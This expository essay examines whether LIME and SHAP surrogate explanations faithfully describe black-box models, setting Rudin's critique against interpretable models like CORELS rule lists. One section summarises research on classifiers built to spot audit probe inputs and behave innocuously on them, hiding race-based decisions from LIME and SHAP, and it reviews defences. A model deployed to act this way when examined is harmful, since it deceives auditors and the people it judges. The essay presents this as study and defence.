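# Whether accurate surrogate models explain black boxes: LIME, SHAP and Cynthia Rudin's objection

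## How LIME and SHAP build an explanation

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models. Both feed a complicated model many altered versions of an input, record the outputs, and fit a much simpler model to the results. The simple model can predict the complicated model's outputs well, but researchers disagree over whether this explains the complicated model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME to help people judge when to trust a prediction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected that the simple model may rely on quite different features from the complicated one, and argued that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can read directly.

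A black box, in Rudin's usage, is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because its owner keeps it secret. An example of the second kind is COMPAS, a company's proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a black box. A global surrogate approximates the black box on all inputs, while a local surrogate approximates it only near a single input. LIME and SHAP build local surrogates post hoc, meaning after training and without changing the black box. They give the user a feature attribution, which is a number for each input feature showing how much it raised or lowered this one prediction.

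A surrogate can be judged by its fidelity or its faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely its outputs agree with the black box's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness concerns the computation behind those outputs. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it correctly reports what the model relies on. A surrogate that predicted a bank's lending decisions from postcodes might have high fidelity even if the bank's model used only income, but it would be unfaithful. The literature does not use these words consistently. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, call an explanation "locally faithful" when it matches the black box's behaviour near the input, which is fidelity as defined here.

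### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only has to query the black box and needs no access to its internals.

LIME first converts the input into a form people can understand. A text classifier may compute with word embeddings, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so LIME represents the text as a set of words, each either present or absent. It divides an image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. For tabular data, it splits each continuous feature into bands, as *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) describes. The input being explained becomes a string of ones and zeros, which Ribeiro and colleagues write as $x'$.

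The program then makes up new inputs near the old one. For each sample it picks at random how many parts to keep, and which. It turns the resulting string $z'$ back into a real input $z$ by deleting the missing words or greying out the missing patches, and runs the black box $f$ on it. After some thousands of repetitions there is a small dataset of altered inputs and the black box's outputs for them. To this dataset LIME fits a surrogate $g$, choosing the one that solves

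$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. $G$ can be any family of readable models, such as shallow decision trees, but Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, which multiply each part by a weight and add up. Their loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

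$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

The exponential kernel $\pi_x$ makes the surrogate local by giving less weight to altered inputs farther from the original. $D$ is the distance between the altered input and the original (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images), and $\sigma$ is the kernel's width. An altered input identical to the original has weight 1. The weight falls to about 0.37 at a distance of one width and about 0.02 at two widths, so errors far from the original hardly count.

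The penalty $\Omega$ is infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero weights, and zero otherwise. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects $K$ features with Lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, and then sets their weights by least squares. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

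One classifier in the paper sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned an accident of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers simple enough for them to know which features each prediction used. These were sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is direct evidence about faithfulness, but only for models that did not need a surrogate.

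Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. First, the chosen parts cannot represent some kinds of behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no list of present and absent patches can convey that, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Second, if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear surrogate that fits it. They suggest measuring how closely the surrogate matches the black box on the sampled inputs and showing the user the result.

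What counts as close to the point being explained is also a choice. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data with eight features from a known decision tree. A different set of three features mattered in each of the tree's six regions. The researchers trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. The selected features varied from run to run because LIME samples at random. In several regions, LIME mostly picked the features that separate the regions and missed those that mattered inside the region. For one such point, LIME picked the right three features when Zhang and colleagues drew the samples from a tenth of the default distance.

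### SHAP

A year after LIME, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out to replace such choices with principles. They start by noting that a simple model is its own best explanation. A complicated model can't be, so they use an "explanation model", which they define as any interpretable approximation of the original. This definition relies on the assumption that an approximation can explain the original model, which Rudin disputes. The rest of their paper works out which approximation to use.

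They noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce surrogates of one form:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $\phi_0$ is a base value, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. The form is additive, so each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of which others are present. Lundberg and Lee then require three properties.

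- Local accuracy: the base value and the attributions add up to exactly the black box's output for the input under explanation.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input has an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's attribution does not fall.

Their theorem states that only one set of attributions has all three, and that it consists of the Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. Imagine the features joining one at a time. Each arrival changes the model's output by some amount, and that amount depends on who is already there. The Shapley value of a feature is the average of the change it makes, over all possible orders of arrival:

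$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $f_x(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

The theorem needs a symmetry assumption, which requires two features that contribute equally in every combination to have equal attributions. Lundberg and Lee included it in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) but dropped it as redundant in 2017. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg's 2025 bachelor thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that it is not redundant. A rule that removes the features in one fixed order and credits each with the drop that follows has all three properties. But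 if two interchangeable features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, the rule gives 2 to one and 1 to the other. Van Batenburg proves uniqueness in full after restoring symmetry and restricting the conditions to features present in the input. Few people would object to symmetry, but the theorem only shows how to choose the attributions for an additive surrogate. It doesn't establish whether an additive surrogate suits the black box in question.

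Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression yields Shapley values under the right settings. The complexity penalty has to go, and the weight of a sample with $|z'|$ features present becomes

$$\pi_{x'}(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the samples that keep all the features or none, which forces the surrogate to agree with the black box on both. Between these extremes, the weights are symmetric. With ten features, a sample that keeps either one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a sample that keeps five has about a seventieth of that. LIME's kernel, by contrast, falls steadily with distance from the input. SHAP is local in the sense that it explains one prediction, but samples that keep almost none of the input's features still count heavily. In a test on a decision tree with ten features, Lundberg and Lee found that some effects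 changed sign between LIME's kernel and theirs.

Few models accept an input with missing features, so SHAP needs a way to fill them in. Lundberg and Lee define the output on a partial input as a conditional expectation, $f_x(S) = E[f(z) \mid z_S]$, which is the model's average output over all cases that share the known values. If all we know about an applicant is that she has a steady income, this is the average output for people with steady incomes. Such averages are hard to estimate for every combination of features, so Kernel SHAP usually assumes that the features are independent. It keeps the known values and fills in the rest from other rows of the data, including rows for people without steady incomes. According to the SHAP software library's documentation, the user supplies these rows as a "background dataset". Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when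 features are dependent*, warn that the results can be very wrong when features are correlated. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends the independent version as the better definition.

With $M$ features there are $2^M$ combinations, and Aas and colleagues estimate that exact computation becomes impractical beyond about ten features. Kernel SHAP therefore makes a further approximation by sampling the combinations. By default, the library evaluates the model $2M + 2{,}048$ times for each prediction. Tree SHAP is a faster method for models built from decision trees. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) used it to explain a model of 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

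LIME and SHAP values would measure different things even if both were computed perfectly. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a driver's risk of crashing. The SHAP values add up to the difference between that driver's predicted risk and the average for all drivers, while the LIME values add up to the difference from the average for similar drivers.

### A loan model and its additive twin

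Suppose a lender's model gives a repayment score of 0.7 to applicants who have a steady income and have missed no payments, and 0.1 to everyone else. One applicant meets both conditions and so scores 0.7. A condition counts as "missing" if it isn't met, so the baseline is an applicant who meets neither.

Adding steady income first leaves the score at 0.1, because the score rises only when the clean payment record is present too. Adding it after the payment record raises the score by 0.6, so its average contribution is 0.3. The payment record gets 0.3 by the same reasoning. Adding both contributions to the base value of 0.1 gives 0.7, as local accuracy requires.

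A plain linear regression on the four possible cases, weighted equally, also gives each condition a coefficient of 0.3. But its intercept is −0.05, so it predicts 0.55 for the applicant whose score is 0.7. Its R squared, the share of the variation in the scores that it accounts for, is 0.67.

Now take another lender, whose model starts at 0.1 and adds 0.3 for each condition the applicant meets.

| Conditions the applicant meets | Two-condition model | Additive model | Equal-weight linear fit to the two-condition model |
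|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Steady income only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| No missed payment only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

The SHAP values for the additive model are also 0.3 and 0.3, on the same base value. The additive model is exactly the surrogate that SHAP builds for the two-condition model. An applicant given the explanation "steady income +0.3, no missed payment +0.3" therefore cannot tell which lender it came from. But if she loses her job, her score falls to 0.1 under the two-condition model and to 0.4 under the additive model.

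A measure of fit would show the difference, since the linear regression matches the additive model perfectly but the two-condition model only in part. Local accuracy cannot show it, because for any black box it guarantees agreement only at the one input the applicant already knows about.

LIME's coefficients can also depend on its kernel. If the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, the cases with one condition missing have a weight of one half, and the case with neither has a weight of one quarter, the coefficients for the two-condition model rise from 0.3 to 0.4. As the kernel narrows further, they approach 0.6, which is exactly what the applicant would lose if one condition failed. For the additive model, they stay at 0.3 at every width. A narrow enough LIME fit can therefore distinguish the two lenders' models, but the surrogate becomes badly wrong a little further from the applicant's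 case. With coefficients of 0.6, it predicts a score of −0.5 for someone who meets neither condition.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee, who developed SHAP, discuss this problem using a disease score with the same structure, in which fever and cough together raise the risk from an average of 20 to 80, and each symptom gets 30. They showed the model to 34 people recruited online, and most often people divided the 60 points equally. An equal split is a natural way to assign credit, but it does not show that neither symptom has any effect alone. Lundberg and colleagues write that attribution methods "must divide the impact of an interaction among each feature", and they propose computing a separate value for each pair of features. In the loan case, the pair then accounts for the whole 0.6 in the two-condition model and for nothing in the additive one, which distinguishes the two models. However, the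 user has to read a table of pairs instead of a list, and the table does not separate out effects that need three features at once.

Interactions of this kind occur in ordinary data. Gosiewska and Biecek trained a random forest on the passenger list of the *Titanic*, and it gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. LIME's values for this prediction were −0.16 for his age, +0.41 for his sex and −0.03 for his ticket class. SHAP's were +0.41, −0.09 and +0.24, the opposite sign in all three. When they added the features one at a time, travelling second class lowered his predicted chance of survival by 7 percentage points if class was added before age and raised it by 48 points if it was added after. SHAP averages over such orders, and the average doesn't show that class matters differently for children and adults.

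In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) call LIME and SHAP the most common explanation methods in practice and put the two methods' combined citations at over 100,000. Oh and Jin list scientific uses of post-hoc methods, including these two, in fields from neuroscience to economics.

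## Whether matching a model's predictions shows how it reaches them

Rudin's strongest argument against surrogates is that a surrogate may use different features than the black box does. She also argues that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary, and that nobody can rely on an explanation that is right only 90% of the time.

### Perfect and imperfect copies

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong". She argues that if an explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box, and people could use the explanation instead. This argument is sound for a global surrogate. If a short list of rules reproduced every output of a bank's model, the bank could run the rules and discard the model.

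The argument does not hold for local explanations. A decision tree that applies ten yes-or-no tests before each prediction can have 1,024 endpoints, too many for anyone to understand. But each prediction depends on the results of only ten tests, and listing those results gives a complete and correct account of how the tree reached it. Rudin accepts this, noting that some logical models are large although each explanation is small. Ribeiro and colleagues also grant that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful to a model unless it describes the whole model, so they require only that it match the model near the input.

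But the tree's explanations come from its own structure, while LIME and SHAP have to work from the black box's outputs. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a result that is close to Rudin's claim and does cover local explanations. They imagine a user who knows what kind of function the black box is and what it predicts for one input. An explanation that repeated the prediction would be perfectly accurate but rule out no further functions. They therefore call an explanation informative only if it leaves the user with a less complex set of possible functions. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels.

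By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative if the user knows only that the black box is a decision tree, which could be any size, but informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients, which LIME approximates, are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because the function's slope can change just beyond the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations help only if the black box is fairly simple, or if its owner vouches that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. A user may have good reason to expect a trained model to be smooth, but cannot learn this from the explanation.

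Rudin argues that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so people cannot know whether to trust the explanation of a given decision, or the black box itself. This argument is easier to answer, because anyone who has both outputs can compare them. If the surrogate disagrees with the black box about 100 of 1,000 applicants, the lender can withhold those 100 explanations and give only the 900 for which the outputs match. This could still be unfair, since all 100 applicants might belong to a minority of 200, half of whom would get no explanation. The comparison does not help with SHAP, because its surrogate always agrees with the black box at the input being explained. Matching outputs also do not show that the surrogate and the black box reached them for the same reasons.

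### The same outputs from other features

Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in all of Rudin's datasets, so a surrogate could predict such a model's outputs fairly well from race. It would give explanations such as "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", which would misdescribe how the model works.

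Rudin suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it investigated COMPAS. By her account, ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores and found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history. It then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

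A made-up case shows how nonlinearity can produce this error. Suppose a secret risk score is 1 for people under 25 and 0 for everyone older. An investigator codes age as 0 for under 25, 1 for 25 to 44, and 2 for 45 and over. In the investigator's data, everyone in group A is either under 25 or at least 45, and everyone in group B is between 25 and 44. This linear formula then reproduces every score exactly:

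$$\text{score} = 1 - 0.5 \times \text{age code} - 0.5 \times \text{(1 for group B, 0 for group A)}$$

The formula takes half a point off for belonging to group B, although the score depends only on age. It is therefore unfaithful to how the score is calculated, even though it matches the score in every recorded case. Real data rarely show such an extreme pattern, but a weaker version would distort a regression in the same direction.

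Rudin proposes calling surrogate models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. A trend can matter in its own right. If a score is higher for one group than for another, that is a fact about the score's effects, whichever features produce the difference.

Rawal and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news outlet The Markup. The auditors could not query Amazon's system, so they trained a model on scraped listings to imitate it. Rawal and colleagues trained another imitation with the same test accuracy, 69%, and SHAP ranked its features differently. Neither model was a close copy of Amazon's system at that accuracy, so the result shows only that mediocre copies can differ internally, a weaker claim than Rudin's about nearly perfect ones.

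LIME can avoid the problem in the COMPAS example because, unlike a regression on recorded scores, it alters inputs and runs the black box on them. In the made-up case, it could create a member of group B who is under 25. The black box would give that person a score of 1, and the apparent effect of the group would disappear. Changing a feature that the black box never uses cannot change the output, so LIME should give that feature a weight close to zero.

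The 2016 test supports this reply, since LIME recovered over 90% of the words that simple classifiers used to sort reviews of books and DVDs. But the test measured recall, which counts the words that LIME found and ignores any that it wrongly added. The result also may not carry over to complicated models. In a linear model, a word has the same effect in every review, so almost any set of altered reviews will reveal it. In a complicated model, the effect may appear only in combinations of words that the altered reviews seldom include. Even in the 2016 test, a rival method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regressions, because removing a single word often changed nothing. Günther and colleagues also note that LIME provably recovers the coefficients of linear functions, and SHAP those of linear and additive ones, but that no such guarantees exist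 for complex functions.

Ribeiro and colleagues had no list of the true features for black boxes such as random forests, so they ran a different test. They marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and checked whether LIME's surrogate could identify which predictions would change if those words were removed. LIME did better than three other methods. This is evidence that LIME can predict how deleting words changes the output of models too complicated to read, though it fits its surrogates to the same kind of deletions.

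Even an explanation that identifies the right features may omit how the model uses them. Rudin shows two almost identical heatmaps of where a neural network "looks" in one image, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

### How SHAP treats missing features

Whether SHAP gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use depends on how the method fills in missing values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum give a minimal example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and 0 and 1 are equally common. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the average output is 0.5, so SHAP has a difference of 0.5 to divide between the features.

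| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional expectations, learning that $x_2$ is 1 raises the expected output to 1, because $x_1$ must then be 1 as well. Each feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets an attribution of 0.25 on average. If SHAP assumes independence, learning $x_2$ doesn't change the expected output, so $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0.

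The conditional method thus credits a feature that the model never uses. The other method avoids this by running the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. It needs these inputs because a second model that returned $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ would give the same output in every real case, so only impossible inputs can distinguish the two models. The conditional method would give both models the same explanation, 0.25 and 0.25.

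Janzing and his co-authors defend the version of SHAP that assumes features are independent, which Lundberg and Lee treated as only an approximation. A program's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the world. So to find out what one input does, they argue, we should set it and leave the others as they would have been.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also criticise the conditional method. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP values also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness audit this could persuade people that a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not. They also point out that if each of an input's values occurs nowhere else in the data, and the method takes its averages directly from those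 data, every feature gets an equal share, whatever the model computes.

Some researchers defend the conditional method. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the view that crediting a feature the model doesn't read can be an advantage, because the feature may influence the model indirectly. For example, a lender's model that reads postcodes but not race may still treat applicants differently by race, and conditional values can show this. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third method, which accounts for how the features cause one another in the real world.

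*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the two original methods measure different things. The method that assumes independence measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value. The conditional method measures how the expected prediction changes when we learn the feature's value. The paper recommends that authors state which one they compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values standard, but Günther and colleagues report that practitioners mainly use the version that assumes independence.

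Conditional SHAP values are summaries of predictions in Rudin's sense. SHAP values that assume features are independent come closer to showing which features the model uses, but they depend on how it behaves on combinations of feature values that never occur.

### Explanations that fit only the probe inputs

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how a dishonest company could get a biased model through an audit by exploiting the made-up inputs that LIME and SHAP use to probe it. On the COMPAS data, the paper's classifier judged real records by race alone but behaved innocuously on the made-up inputs. When it judged those inputs by a single decoy feature unrelated to race, LIME ranked the decoy, rather than race, as the top feature for 100% of test cases, and SHAP did so for 84%.

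The classifier built to fool LIME made the race-based decision on every held-out record. The one built to fool SHAP did so on only 91% of them, so it gave up some of the bias it was meant to hide. SHAP was also harder to fool when there were two decoy features, with race no longer ranked as the most important feature in 67% of cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's local accuracy property, which tends to spread credit over several features.

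LIME's surrogates correctly described how the classifier treated the probe inputs, but not how it treated the people in the dataset. Measuring the surrogate's fit on the probe inputs, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, would not expose the problem, because the classifier behaves well on those inputs.

Few developers would build such a classifier, but ordinary training also does little to control how a model responds to impossible inputs. Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset so that age had no correlation with the disease, trained a model on it, and found that SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance. They count this as an error because they want to learn about diabetes. But it may be a correct description of the model, because a model can respond to a feature that does not help it predict.

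Later defences have had partial success. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They tested the product against classifiers that varied in how well they could tell probe inputs from real records. LIME alone resists the weaker classifiers and then fails abruptly, while SHAP starts to fail earlier but more gradually. The product stayed more than 80% accurate until the classifiers' detection score reached about 0.75 out of 1, then declined gradually. They did not test it against an attack designed for the combination. Slack and colleagues had found that classifiers built to deceive LIME do not deceive SHAP, so some of the improvement may come from using attacks that were not designed to deceive both methods together.

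Rawal and colleagues avoid made-up inputs. Their method, Rule of Thumb, fits one additive model to recorded inputs and outputs, while hiding random subsets of the features so that the model learns how much each one reveals by itself. They tested it in ten experiments on classifiers like those Slack and colleagues built. Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in all cases in six experiments and in more than 89% of cases in the other four. LIME and SHAP ranked it first in no more than 5% of cases, with one exception.

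This protection also limits what Rule of Thumb can show. Because it uses only real cases, it would give both features equal credit in the example where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. It could detect that a score tracks race, but not whether COMPAS uses race itself or only features correlated with it.

### Disagreement and impossibility results

LIME and SHAP gave opposite signs to all three features of the young *Titanic* passenger, and such conflicts are common. Günther and colleagues cite two 2022 studies, by Bordt and others and by Krishna and others, as evidence that different methods tend to give widely different results. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, a random forest put a 30-year-old's probability of diabetes at 0.235. The patient's age raised this probability according to SHAP but lowered it according to Rule of Thumb. The methods may measure different things, so such a conflict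 need not mean that one of them is mistaken. But a patient who receives only one of the two charts has no way of knowing that the methods disagree.

The same method can also give different results when developers retrain a model on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings of feature importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that some instability is unavoidable when features are correlated. Suppose one training run yields a model that relies more on income than on debt, and another yields the reverse. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either be wrong about one of them or declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties. They do not blame SHAP, which may be describing each model correctly. The instability is still a problem for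 a lender that tells applicants income was the main reason for a refusal, when retraining the model could have made debt the main reason.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether attributions can answer practical questions about a single model, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. They prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, users of any method with completeness and linearity cannot count on doing better than random guessing at answering such questions. SHAP has both properties. Completeness is local accuracy with the average output as the base value. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would have alone.

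An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a score depends only on income, an applicant scores 0.7, and the average is 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be +0.2, whether a small raise would increase or reduce her score. By linearity, the same is true of each feature in any model that adds up the features' separate effects.

The theorems assume that the feature can vary continuously near the input and that some of the background data lie outside the range the user is asking about. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with many different behaviours elsewhere, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet and linear models do not. The theorems concern a method's worst case, so they do not show that SHAP misleads people about most models in use. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, both in theory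 for a range of polynomial models and in tests on eight standard datasets. The theorems do not cover LIME, but as a local approximation it can fail when the user asks about inputs outside the neighbourhood it samples.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, one can run the model with higher incomes, without using a surrogate. This requires access to the model, which the owner of a secret score may refuse. Even regulators may lack that access. Rawal and colleagues interpret the EU's AI Act as letting regulators see test data and recorded outputs, but not always letting them try new inputs.

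## Whether interpretable models can replace black boxes

Nobody would need to explain a black box if a readable model predicted just as well. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, though she does not say that such a model always exists. She writes that for structured data with meaningful features (tables with columns such as age or income, unlike the pixels of an image), complicated classifiers often perform no better than much simpler ones after preprocessing. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and Carlson go further and write that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate, interpretable model, even among deep neural networks.

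### Short rule lists

Rudin's main example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned this model from data:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
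- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list and COMPAS, the secret risk score, have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, which staff enter from a survey. If they mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of surveys with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. A judge can also see what the list leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know COMPAS leaves this out too.

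The example comes from one county, and the two models may flag different people even though their error rates are equal. It shows that a public model can match a secret one, but not that a simple model can match a complicated one, because COMPAS was designed by experts rather than produced by machine learning. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. For the second claim, she cites two other studies, one of them partly her own, as evidence that interpretable and standard machine learning methods predict reoffending about equally well.

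CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises the error rate plus a charge for length:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f) \right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of possible rule lists, $n$ is the number of training cases, and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, another rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point for CORELS to add it. Suppose a list of three rules misclassifies 35% of cases, for a total of 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38. CORELS would reject a fourth rule that lowered the error to 34.5%, because the total would rise to 0.385. If the fourth rule lowered the error to 33%, the total would fall to 0.37 and CORELS would accept it.

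Finding the best list is computationally hard because there are so many possible lists. Older methods such as CART, a decision tree algorithm from 1984, avoid the problem by adding one condition at a time, but Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most lists without checking them, and it found the provably best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

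Building an interpretable model also requires someone with knowledge of the field to decide what counts as interpretable and construct the features, and many organisations have no analysts trained to do so. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train. On classification tasks no method was reliably best, and the properties of a dataset did not predict which would perform best, so an analyst may have to try several. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model.

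Her second example is a 2018 challenge run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data. She and her colleagues instead submitted an interpretable additive model, which won the FICO Recognition Prize.

### The Rashomon set argument

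Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that a dataset often admits many different models that predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error $\hat{L}$ on the data is within a margin $\theta$ of the best model's:

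$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Rudin argues that if this set is large, it probably contains a model that people can read. In 2019 she presented this as a theory that might hold, and her group has since tried to prove parts of it. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) examine when a large set must contain simple models. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the often large size of the set to noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes. For example, the police may rearrest only one of two people with identical records, for instance because the other found a job.

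| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Noisier outcomes increase the variance of a model's errors | Proved for several kinds of noise |
| Higher variance makes models do worse on new data than in training | A proved upper bound on the gap loosens; the gap widened on four datasets |
| Analysts respond by choosing a simpler class of models | Simulated: a standard validation procedure chose shallower trees as noise rose |
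| In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best in that class | Observed on 19 datasets; proved for decision trees under certain assumptions |
| A large Rashomon set contains simple models | Proved, if simple models can closely approximate the complex ones |
| People can read these simple models | Conjecture |

The proof that a large Rashomon set contains simple models makes two assumptions. Every model in the set must have a simple model within a distance $\delta$, and a small change to a model must change its error only slightly. The set then contains at least as many simple models as there are separate balls of radius $\delta$ that fit inside it. But the result depends mostly on the first assumption, because if the best model has a simple model close enough to it, that simple model predicts nearly as well, whether or not there are many other good models.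 Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

In these theorems, a "simple" model is one from a class that is small by the measures of statistical learning theory, and it need not be readable. The 2019 paper cites an approximation result for models that, like decision trees, predict a constant value within each of $N$ regions. With $d$ features, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. With ten features, halving that error therefore takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many regions, far more than anyone could read.

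*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin's group, suggests running many kinds of algorithm on the data. As a rule of thumb, if they perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile. Computing the set itself takes immense memory and time, even for small decision trees. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) approximate it with far less of both and regularly recover almost all of it. Domain experts can then choose among models that are both small and accurate, if any exist for the dataset.

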